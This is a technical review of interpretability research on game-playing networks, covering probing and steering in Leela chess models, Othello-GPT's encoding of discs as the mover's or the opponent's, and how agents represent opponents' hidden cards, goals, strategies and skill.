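The perfect scores for pawns and knights are unsurprising, since the input already marks each side's pieces. The features for defended squares and threats represent information that the input doesn't give directly. Their recall is low, probably because each concept is split across several narrower features, as Lin and colleagues suggest.

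They also tested whether the network uses one of the opponent's features. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black has a rook on f7, but Black's knight on g7 blocks it from defending the pawn, so the feature for squares defended by an enemy rook is active on g7 and inactive on h7. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of only 28.75%, lower than its probability for capturing the knight with a pawn.

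Lin and colleagues copied the rook feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%, a drop of 1.37 in log odds. Several later features related to attacking h7 also turned off.

This intervention adds a defence instead of suppressing one, as the argument about best replies calls for, and the player's move becomes less likely. However, it covers only one position, and copying an unrelated feature of the same size to h7 would show how much of the drop in probability is specific to the rook. The feature also describes what the rook defends on the current board, which the network could use without predicting that the rook will capture on h7.

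The same may be true of forced replies. Lin and colleagues also examined a position with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4. They found that some of the features supporting the knight move are on h4 and represent the rook's coming attack, while others are on g6 and represent the h7 pawn's defense of that square. The network may therefore store the player's follow-up as a future move and the opponent's reply as a property of the sacrifice square. In that case, a researcher who looked only for predicted moves would miss the reply. BT4 is a different network from the one in the patching experiments, so this is only a possible explanation for the patching results.

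Separate features for the two sides' pieces don't show that the network encodes the two sides separately. In the last layer, the same decomposition has one feature for positions with a value above +0.8 and another for positions below −0.8. These are two ends of one scale, so two features need not mean that the network stores two quantities, as with the factors found in AlphaZero. The same could be true of features for the two sides' threats or defended squares.

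Lin and colleagues do not compare matched features, such as one for squares defended by the player's rook and one for squares defended by the opponent's rook. The closest pair in their table represents the player's checks and the opponent's mate threats. These features represent different concepts and come from different layers (13 and 1), so any difference between them could have causes other than whose pieces they describe. A matched pair may well exist, though, among the thousands of features they didn't label.

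Lin and colleagues have already used a method that would suit the comparison. They took three features that carry information about where the player's bishop can move and calculated the cosine similarity between the directions these features add to the activations. The values ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, against an average of 0.17 for random features. For a matched pair of features, one from each side, a similarity near −1 would indicate a single scale with its sign reversed. A similarity near +1 would mean that the network records much the same thing on a defended square regardless of which side defends it. A value near the random average would support separate encodings, and steering each feature in turn could then show whether later layers also use them separately.

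### Solutions that the network discards

In the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, Leela's final choice is always the right move. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles where it isn't. They fed the activations from intermediate layers directly into the policy output to get the move the network would choose at each depth. They used nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They also collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

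The earlier results held up. Patching the follow-up's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved puzzles. Removing the single weight in L12H12 also affected the solution directly. Among puzzles where the patching test detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end, removing that weight displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% for removing all the head's other weights.

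The replication adds little about the opponent's replies. Its patching analysis combines the follow-up's square with the squares of all later moves, including the opponent's, and takes the largest effect among them. When a reply has a square of its own, the analysis groups that square with the remaining ones, and Sandmann and colleagues report no separate result for it.

Their explanation for the discarded solutions does involve both players, however. Many of the correct moves are sacrifices, and the last layers shift towards safer play. To measure this shift, they used four scores from Stockfish: the threats made by each side, the safety of the player's king and the vulnerability of the opponent's. For each score c, they calculated how much the policy's moves would change it on average,

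Σ π(m) · (c(s after m) − c(s))

where π(m) is the probability of move m in position s. They then found the direction in the activations that changes this average fastest, and steered the network along it.

Steering the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats produced the largest improvement. At layer 13, this raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 discarded solutions. Steering the network towards making more threats of its own helped too, but less.

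The difference is a small clue about how the network treats the two sides. Sandmann and colleagues scaled all their steering directions to the same size and tried each one with both signs. If the directions for the player's threats and the opponent's had been exact opposites, their best results should have been the same. The directions could still overlap heavily. For all four scores, steering the network to play less cautiously improved the results, which is what would happen if all four reflected one general preference for safety. The directions also describe which moves the network prefers, not how it represents threats.

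Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the network's evaluations agree when the turn passes to the opponent. They ran it on the position after each legal move, where it evaluates from the opponent's side, and swapped the win and loss probabilities. If the evaluations are consistent, the policy-weighted average over all moves should equal the evaluation of the original position. For the discarded solutions, the player's chance of winning was 21.6% by direct estimate and 23.0% by the average. For the solved puzzles, it was 63.0% and 70.4%. The evaluations from the two sides are therefore roughly compatible. But each comes from a separate run with the board turned around, so the agreement doesn't show how the network represents the opponent's reply within a single run.

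Both Jenner and colleagues and Cruz used a fine-tuned version of Leela that takes in only the current board, so it can't infer who the opponent is. Sandmann and colleagues instead used the original version for their main experiments. They downloaded the game behind each puzzle and gave the network the seven preceding positions, so its input included several recent moves by each human player. They didn't test whether those moves affected how the network represented the opponent. A researcher could run a first test fairly easily with the downloaded games by keeping the current position fixed, replacing its history with one in which the opponent played much worse, and checking whether the activations for the opponent's replies change.

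## What do Othello models show about "mine", "yours" and who is playing?

Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello from plain lists of moves, and it came to encode each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, not by whether it is black or white. Training alone can therefore produce a division between "mine" and "yours". Chess networks such as AlphaZero and Leela can't be used to test this, because their input already separates the mover's pieces from the opponent's. A later project on a network similar to Othello-GPT also varied what kind of player was choosing the moves.

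### Learning a game from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this has to pass. Black moves first, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

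Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers and 512 activations for each move, on 20 million games. The network receives the squares played so far and predicts the next one. Each square is one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the input doesn't include the layout of the board, the colours of the discs or which player made each move. Othello-GPT is also not trained to win. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves.

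Othello-GPT is useful here because its training games alternate between two unlabelled players. It never plays during training, so it is not a self-play agent.

After training, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory of past games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another network without games that used one particular opening move out of the four possible, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

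To work out which moves are legal, Othello-GPT needs some equivalent of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which have a small hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. On the random network they were still wrong more than 25% of the time, so the hidden layer could not work out the board by itself. Othello-GPT seemed to represent the board in a form that no linear probe could read.

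### Relabelling the discs

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post by Nanda, reports that some of the network's neurons were active only on every other move. One neuron seemed to respond to a white disc next to a black one on a particular diagonal on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pair with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Black normally makes the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the neuron was responding to an opponent's disc followed by one of the mover's own.

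Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. With these labels, linear probes did slightly better than the non-linear ones had done with colours:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
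|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Their baseline for a network with random weights was only about 35%. This is oddly low, since Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a stricter baseline, a predictor that knows which player placed each disc but ignores all later changes of colour. It is 80% accurate for black and white and 81% for mine and yours. Garg then calculates how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

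(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The linear colour probe scored 74% in this analysis, which gives (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or −0.3. This is worse than assuming that discs are never turned over. For mine and yours, the linear probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The two baselines are almost equal, so the relative labels are no easier to work out from the moves than the colours are. The network must have converted the moves into this form.

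### Why a linear probe misses the colours

A short calculation shows how a network can contain all the information about colour and still defeat a linear probe. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the mover and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc is then

c = m × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, w₁m + w₂t + b, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc require

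w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

and adding these gives b > 0. The two cases with a white disc require

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

and adding these gives b < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both.

A probe in this situation can still recognise empty squares. If it identifies all of them and guesses the colour of every disc, it will be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the other 47%, or 76.5% in total. The linear colour probes scored about 75%.

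Nanda guesses that the non-linear probes succeeded by combining m and t in their hidden layer. In support of this, Nanda found that linear colour probes trained only on odd-numbered moves, or only on even-numbered ones, were nearly perfect, and that the two probes' weights were close to negatives of each other. A single linear probe trained on all the moves has to average the two, so they cancel out.

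### Whether the network uses these labels

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network's predictions depend on these labels, by editing its activations. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc instead, it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.73.

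OthelloGPT also seems to have no spare copy of its "mine" and "yours" directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained linear probes on the model's fifth layer, removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate for guessing among three labels.

The network's attention heads give some idea of how it computes the labels. Nanda and colleagues found two heads in the first layer that attend only to the mover's earlier moves and three that attend only to the opponent's. The roles swap after each move, so each head switches to the other player's moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own version of the network and found that almost all the heads in the third and fourth layers were of these two kinds. They found such heads even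 in a network with a single layer.

Linear probes for mine and yours were 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% from the sixth onwards, while the colour probes stayed at about 75% throughout. But edits to the network's internal board worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probes there were as accurate as in any other layer. The edits also didn't change the single-layer network's predictions, even though probes could decode most of its board.

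### Why "mine" and "yours" suit the task

The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, so swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. To decide whether a square is legal, the network only needs to represent which discs belong to the mover. Nanda's neuron, for example, detects a legal move when the square is empty, the next one along the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the mover's. If the network labelled discs black and white, it would need one such pattern for each colour and a check on whose turn it is.

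Changing the label of every disc after every move would be wasteful for a program that stored one board and updated it. A transformer works out the board separately at each place in the list of moves, so it has no old labels to correct.

A disc that stays black for three moves is "mine" when Black is about to move, "yours" when White is, and then "mine" again. The label follows the turn, so it encodes a role and not a lasting self, which would have to remain the same party from one move to the next. The researchers chose the words "mine" and "yours", but "next player's" and "last player's" would describe the labels equally well. Othello-GPT is neither player, since it learned only to predict moves that a random program had made.

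AlphaZero might well have found this division without being given it. A chess network would have slightly more to learn, though, because pawns move in opposite directions, so the board has to be turned around as well as the colours swapped. Language models trained on written chess games offer some support. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that, in earlier work on such models, linear probes succeeded with mine and yours but failed with white and black. However, it also mentions measurements taken only where White is about to move. "Mine" always means "white" there, so a probe trained on those positions can't distinguish the two codes.

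### One scale or two?

Disc ownership can't show whether a network has separate features for the two players or one feature with its sign reversed, because every disc belongs to one player or the other, so "not mine" already means "yours". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that uses the same three vectors, for "current player", "opponent" and "empty", on every square. One axis separated empty squares from occupied ones, and another separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. We would expect three mutually exclusive labels to produce this pattern, and Lee and colleagues avoid claiming that the network itself builds its board from such parts.

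Legal moves would make a better test because, like threats in chess, they can vary separately for the two players. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) come close to testing this in *From States to Dynamics*. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal if it had been the opponent's turn. Linear probes on the network's activations could distinguish legal moves and all three kinds of illegal move from one another.

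To recognise a move made out of turn, the network or the probe has to apply the trapping rule with the players' roles swapped. The result therefore suggests that the network contains some information about the opponent's legal moves, although it is trained at each step to predict only the mover's. Cao and colleagues did not alter the activations, so we don't know whether the network uses this information. A follow-up could repeat the test proposed for queen captures, using empty squares where both players or neither could legally move.

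### Other rules and other networks

If the relative labels come from the rules, they should also appear in other games whose rules depend on who owns the discs. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello and several variants, separately and in pairs. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a new disc only needs to touch one of the mover's own. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" for every game. In networks trained on two games, directions found with one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as directions found with that other game.

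Whether a move is legal depends on the mover's discs in each of these variants, so the results fit the explanation. A stronger test would use a game in which Black and White follow different rules. A network would then need to track the actual colours, so a linear probe for black and white should succeed.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and the mapped activations had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.97 on the random games. They trained no probes for either set of labels, so their work does not replicate the relative code, although Chawla and colleagues cite it as a replication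 of the earlier findings in other architectures.

This bears indirectly on the question. A linear map, like a linear probe, can't turn relative labels into colours, so a model that used one code should be hard to align with a model that used the other. But the similarity could also come from simpler information, such as how many moves the players have made. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and their top choice was still illegal 27% to 38% of the time on the random games. The evidence for the relative code therefore comes mainly from GPT-style networks of Othello-GPT's size or smaller. Some later work, such as *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), adopts the relative labels from the start and doesn't test the finding again.

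### Changing whose turn it is

The network could label most discs "mine" or "yours" by counting back from the current move, because the players alternate. But the four starting discs have fixed colours, so labelling them also requires information about which colour is about to move. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a University of Chicago research project, Baldwin looked for this information in the network and tried to change it.

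Baldwin trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games, and it then predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Linear probes for the next colour to play quickly reached more than 99% accuracy. The directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were nearly negatives of each other, as expected when there are only two possible answers.

Which colour moves next usually depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. Passes break this pattern because one colour then places two discs in a row. They are rare enough that a probe could score very highly using only the number of moves, so testing it only on positions that follow a pass would be a good check. This would also show whether "mine" follows the player about to move or just alternates with each move.

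To switch the turn from White to Black, Baldwin added the "black to play" direction to the activations after an early layer. The input and the board that the probes read at that layer stayed the same. But over the next few layers, the network rebuilt the board to match the new turn, so "mine" discs became "yours" and vice versa. In one example, with the edit after the first layer, the final predictions were almost exactly the legal moves for the other colour. The network also gave high probability to two illegal moves, apparently because the rebuilt board contained a few mistakes.

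The edit could work as late as the third layer, though it had to be stronger in later layers. In a larger set of tests on the first layer, it mostly failed during the first several moves of a game and worked consistently after that. The network therefore uses the turn to determine whose discs are whose. The edit is better evidence for this than the probe's accuracy, because changing one variable altered the reading of the whole board in roughly the way the rules require.

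The variable stands for a colour, though, not a particular player. "Black to play" has the same value whether Black is a beginner, an expert or a random program.

### Adding a kind of player

In the random games, every player chooses moves in the same way, so working out who is playing would not help the network. Baldwin changed this by generating 5 million games with four artificial types of player, each of which prefers one corner of the board. 80% of the time, a player makes the legal move that is highest in its type's order of preference. Otherwise, it picks a legal move at random.

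Suppose there are eight legal moves and each type prefers a different one. If the network knows the type, it should give the preferred move a probability of

0.8 + 0.2/8 = 0.825

and each of the others 0.025. If it doesn't know the type, the best it can do is to give 0.225 to each of the four preferred moves. The network can also learn the type quickly. If all four types are equally likely at first, a single move that only one of them prefers raises that type's probability from 25% to

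0.825 / (0.825 + 3 × 0.025) = 92%

A network trained on these games picked up the preference. In a game with a bias towards the top left, its predictions favoured that corner within the first three moves.

Linear probes could identify the player's type with up to 99% accuracy. But discs cluster near the player's preferred corner, so a probe might infer the type from the board position alone. To measure this, Baldwin trained the same kind of probe on the original network, which had learned from unbiased games and did not need to represent a player's type. That probe reached 93%. The six-point difference suggests that the new network represents the type to some extent, but most of the accuracy can be explained without such a representation.

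Steering the type worked much less well than steering the turn. Baldwin could sometimes move the network's top choice from the old corner to a new one, for example from top left to top right, but the old corner stayed more likely than the remaining legal moves. No setting reversed the preference completely, from top left to bottom right. The effect of editing a single layer faded before the output, and very strong edits made the network give similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not.

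The board probes help explain this. When Baldwin changed the turn, the board stayed the same at first and then changed to fit the new turn. When he changed the player's type, the board was scrambled immediately and then recovered over the later layers. The direction for the type evidently contained a lot of information about where the discs were. The later layers could still use the true list of moves to restore the board, and perhaps the type as well.

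The separation looked better in the opposite direction. When Baldwin changed one disc in the new network's representation of a position, the network's predictions adjusted to the altered board but kept their bias towards the top left. This was only one example, but it suggests that the network's preference doesn't depend on every detail of the board.

The failure could therefore come from the probe. The type never changes within a game, and the discs near a corner are evidence for it, so a probe trained for accuracy will use the discs as well as the type. Training the probe only on positions that occur equally often under several types, as in the design for opponent-specific encoding, would avoid this. Another option is to subtract from the type direction any part that lies along the directions for the board. If nothing useful remains, the network may have no separate variable for the type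 and may be working out the type's preference from the moves each time.

Chawla and colleagues had more success with a similar hidden variable. Their networks had to infer which of two games a list of moves came from, and some lists were legal in both. Editing the representation of the game in a small part of a network's middle layers changed which rules it applied to these lists, while a matched control edit did not. So a network of this size can represent where its input came from in a way that researchers can manipulate. Using lists that were legal in both games may have made this easier, because the board and the moves don't determine which game is being played.

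Baldwin's experiment is a small-scale version of the identity question in game-playing agents, because the type of player affects the next move and the network can learn the type only from past behaviour. The network trained on unbiased games corresponds to an agent trained by pure self-play. Its 93% score suggests that a probe could identify an opponent from such an agent's activations even if the agent had no use for the information.

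Each game seems to have a single type that governs the moves of both colours, so the network never had to distinguish one player from the other, which is an important part of the question. A new set of games could give Black and White different types. The network might then keep one variable for the type of the player about to move and another for the opponent's, and swap their values after every move, as it does with "mine" and "yours". Or it might tie one variable to Black and the other to White for the whole game, and so represent two players who persist while their roles change.

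## When does an agent represent the particular opponent it faces?

An agent that only plays itself gains nothing by working out who its opponent is. An agent can gain from representing its opponent when opponents differ from one another or hold cards it can't see. Researchers have decoded other players' hidden cards, goals and strategies from the activations of agents in these settings, with varying success. None of these experiments shows that an agent trained to win recognises an individual opponent, and in several of them a simpler explanation could account for much of the result.

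### The hand, the strategy and the player

In poker, an agent might benefit from knowing the opponent's cards, strategy, and identity. The cards are hidden state and change with every deal. The strategy usually lasts from one deal to the next, and the identity stays the same even if the player changes strategy. Researchers also speak of an opponent's type, meaning a class of players who share a strategy or aims.

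To predict the opponent's next action a in a public situation s, an agent could in principle combine all of this:

P(a | history) = Σ P(k, x | history) · P(a | s, x, k)

where the sum runs over every type k and every hidden state x. If the opponent never changes, only x has to appear in the network's activations.

The same action can be evidence about both. Suppose a cautious player bets 90% of strong hands and 10% of weak ones, while a bluffer bets 90% of strong hands and 60% of weak ones. Both players and both kinds of hand are equally likely. After a single bet, the hand is strong with a probability of

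(0.9 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.6) = 72%

and the player is the bluffer with a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. An agent that knew it was facing the cautious player would raise its estimate of a strong hand to 90%, and one that knew it was facing the bluffer would lower it to 60%. A probe for the hand may therefore pick up information about the player, and the reverse. To separate them, a researcher can test the hand probe on one opponent at a time, and test the opponent probe on deals with the same hand.

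Unless an agent receives a name or some other cue, it can't distinguish two opponents who follow exactly the same strategy, so recognising an opponent just means knowing its strategy in enough detail to tell it from everyone else's.

### Estimating a hidden hand

The Indian Rummy agent gives the most direct evidence on whether an agent trained to win represents its opponent's hidden cards. In Mohan's data from 6,000 games against three rule-based opponents, the linear probe's top thirteen cards included an average of 6.1 from the opponent's hand, compared with 4.8 for a card counter. The probe's advantage in AUC was more modest, at 0.744 compared with 0.710.

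The card counter ignored the opponent's pickups from the open pile, which the network's input lists. Suppose 35 cards are unaccounted for and the opponent holds 13 of them. Guessing among the 35 finds 13 × 13/35 = 4.8 cards on average, the same as the card counter. If the opponent has picked up and kept three cards in full view, a better counter would list those three first and guess the other ten. It would find

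3 + 10 × 10/32 = 6.1 cards

which is the probe's score, so the network could match it without inferring anything.

A stricter test would score the probe only on cards the opponent has never shown. An opponent who takes the seven of hearts may well hold the six or the eight, because sequences win the game. If the probe ranked those cards higher than a counter did, the network would probably be inferring hidden cards from the opponent's choices. Comparing the three opponents would also help. They follow different rules, so the same discard can imply different hands, and an agent that had adjusted to its opponent should interpret the discard differently depending on who made it.

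Sobotka and colleagues probed for hidden cards in language models, which had not trained on the game. Three players each received one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. Linear probes on a model's activations predicted an opponent's card more accurately than the model did when asked outright. But the estimates did not keep up with the betting. By Bayes' rule, a new action should change the log odds of two possible cards by

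log P(action | first card) − log P(action | second card)

The researchers measured how strongly changes in the decoded estimates correlated with this quantity. By the third turn, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. A probe can therefore find a useful estimate at one moment even if the network updates it poorly.

The chance-level steering result for one model in poker is also inconclusive. The target was the model's betting in games where the opponent really held a stronger card. The opponent also bets like a player with a strong card in those games, so they differ in the opponent's betting as well as its card.

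In another of their games, The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and they try to find the player who doesn't. Despite their name, the probes for "the chameleon's identity" test for hidden state, because they predict a role that the game assigns at random, like a card.

### Thirty agents playing Capture the Flag

Hidden state can also include where other players are and what they are doing. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and each agent sees only its own screen. For every training game, the program picked one agent at random and drew its teammate and opponents from the others, favouring those of similar strength.

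To find out what an agent's activations contained, the researchers wrote 40 yes/no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each question about five different times, from the recent past to the near future, and trained a linear classifier for each of the 200 combinations. Classifying whether both flags were lying away from their bases gave an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for an agent trained by self-play. Some single activations were also very informative, including one that tracked whether an opponent was holding the flag.

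The main agents faced more varied opponents than the self-play agent, but they also had a more complex memory and learned their own internal rewards instead of using fixed ones. The comparison therefore can't show which difference led to their higher score. Training the same design once by self-play and once in a population would show whether the variety of opponents matters.

The activation for an opponent with the flag represents a role, since it should respond to any opponent who carries the flag. It may also depend partly on the game's display, which shows the status of the flags. In one example, the activation was sensitive at first to the part of the image that showed the flag carrier, and then to the on-screen information after the flag had been returned.

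The examples that Jaderberg and colleagues discuss all concern events in the game, and none concerns which of the 30 agents is playing. Their population would be suitable for probing whether an agent represents its opponent's identity, but two features of the training complicate this. The program matched agents of similar strength, so an opponent's strength revealed little about its identity. Weaker agents also periodically copied the networks of stronger ones, so two agents could play almost identically. A researcher could avoid both problems by freezing the population after training, choosing agents whose play clearly differs, and changing the opponents while keeping the map and the teammate the same.

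### Where is the other agent going?

An agent's goal can be hidden even when its position is visible. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks, one agent at each. The agents were partners, but the method would work just as well with opponents.

Each agent had a network with two hidden layers of 128 activations. After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and trained a separate linear decoder for each step to predict where every agent would end up. Decoders using the first hidden layer identified another agent's final landmark 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was above chance at the first step and rose during the episode. The decoders were generally more accurate for the agent's own destination, as expected, because those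 activations determine where it goes.

Some of the information about partners could come from the agent's own plan. If the three agents end up at three different landmarks, knowing one agent's destination rules it out for the other two. A decoder using only this information would be right about a partner half the time. The accuracies well above 50% therefore suggest that the network had more information about its partners, though some of it may be their positions. Decoders trained on the raw input also predicted the partners' landmarks, but less accurately than those trained on the first hidden layer. The second hidden layer gave lower accuracy again, perhaps because it encodes more about the agent's next action.

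The agent probably did not work out the decoded goal by watching its partners move, because the network has no memory and its input gives the other agents' positions but not their velocities. It can only use the current layout and whatever its weights have stored about how agents usually divide up the landmarks.

Such stored habits can make decoding results misleading, as the first version of the experiment shows. With the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, the third agent ended at the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, so a decoder could predict its goal almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, without using the activations. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the agents' positions in the team before each episode to prevent fixed roles. They used the agents trained this way for the main decoding results.

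In another test, simple programs that always went to fixed landmarks replaced two of the agents. The third agent, which had received the standard training, then had to take the remaining landmark. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the remaining one was the agent's favourite, but in only 5% or 2% when it was one of the other two. The agent had adapted to its usual partners without learning to respond to a particular partner's actions. Agents trained with shuffling did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

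### An opponent's strategy and its type

Sobotka and colleagues separated the opponent's strategy from its type in a repeated game with two actions, A and B. The strategy was a fixed probability of playing A. Their baseline on the visible history could largely recover this probability by counting, but it failed to recover the type.

The prompt described two possible opponents. In one case, the first type plays A with a probability of 0.28 and the second with a probability of 0.63. Suppose the opponent has played A in five of eight rounds. The log odds in favour of the second type are

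5 · log(0.63/0.28) + 3 · log(0.37/0.72) = 2.06

which makes the second type 89% likely if both were equally likely at first. If the prompt had given the two descriptions in the opposite order, the same eight actions would have pointed to the first type. The effect of each action depends on the probabilities in the prompt, so a predictor has to multiply the two kinds of information. A linear predictor can only add them, for the same reason that a linear probe in Othello can't turn "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

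In the larger models, the probe on the network identified the opponent's type correctly more than 75% of the time. But "first type" and "second type" refer to descriptions in the prompt, which change from game to game. The network matched recent behaviour to one of two descriptions, which requires less than recognising a player it had met before.

The comparison became harder to decode as it required more steps. When each type used a different strategy in each of two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt described the types only by their payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each would play, accuracy was close to chance for some models. Accuracy fell in much the same way for a probe with two hidden layers, so the restriction to linear probes doesn't fully explain the drop.

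Good play did not follow the same pattern. When the prompt always included the payoffs, one model chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time in the condition where the type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have chosen its action directly from the history and the payoffs. In games without types, by contrast, the models' activations contained good estimates of the opponent's strategy, yet choosing the best reply to those estimates would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. A network that plays poorly may therefore still have a good estimate of its opponent.

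### Opponents that form beliefs

An opponent that learns has hidden state even in a game without hidden cards. *Beyond Successful Play* tests language models in repeated hide-and-seek, where the seeker wins a round by choosing the same action as the hider. Some of the opponents are programs that estimate what the language model will do next, and the more advanced ones also model how it learns. The experimenters can therefore read such an opponent's current belief and the exact probability of its next action.

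The opponent's learning rule and its settings are part of its type, while its current belief is hidden state. Two opponents of the same type can have different beliefs because they have experienced different games. The probability of an opponent's next action isn't enough to identify its type and belief, since two advanced opponents can be equally likely to choose an action now but respond differently to what happens next.

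The paper measures the models' predictions rather than their activations, but it shows that they lacked information about the opponent's type and settings. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to predict an opponent's next action from the history and a description of that type and those settings. Its mean squared error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it on the same decisions. The experimenters then trained the model further with the description omitted from half the examples, which reduced the error on a test without descriptions to 0.034. The same amount of further training with descriptions in every example gave an error of 0.049 on that test. However, omitting descriptions during training made predictions worse for the simplest type of learner.

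Experiments on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, showed that it could use the opponent's belief far better than it could infer it. When the experimenters supplied the true belief, the share of decisions that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. In a separate test, the model had to estimate the belief from the history, and its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%.

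Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good actions raised its scores against several opponents, but its reports of their beliefs remained worse than a constant guess. Probing the trained network's activations would be a natural next step, because a model may encode an opponent's belief even if it reports that belief badly. The simulator supplies the correct answer for every round, and a researcher could steer the model's estimate towards a different belief to see whether its prediction and action change accordingly.

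### When knowing the opponent pays

Whether an agent benefits from telling its opponents apart depends on which opponents it faces. In a two-action game, for example, a seeker earns 1 point for matching its opponent's action and loses 1 for a mismatch. It is equally likely to face an opponent that plays left 70% of the time or one that plays left 30% of the time. A seeker that knows which opponent it faces can average 0.4 points a round. A seeker that doesn't know can average no more than 0, at least until the opponent's moves reveal which one it is.

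Now suppose the two opponents play left 60% and 90% of the time. The seeker should choose left against both, so knowing which opponent it faces doesn't raise its score. It would still help predict the score, because the seeker earns 0.2 points a round against the first opponent and 0.8 against the second. A network that outputs both a policy and a value could therefore learn to identify the opponent only to predict the value. Steering its representation of the opponent would change the value but should leave the policy unchanged. A researcher who looked only at moves would mistakenly conclude that the steering had failed.

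In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can also play a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It then gives up some winnings against weak players, but it doesn't need to know which opponent it faces. An experiment on opponent-specific encoding should therefore use opponents that each require a different strategy to exploit, and it should reward the agent for exploiting them.

### Reading a player's skill

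Karvonen's chess language model contains information about the skill of human players, as the earlier comparison with a random network showed. This information also affects how the model plays.

To test this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". The larger of two models then played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish in each condition:

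| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

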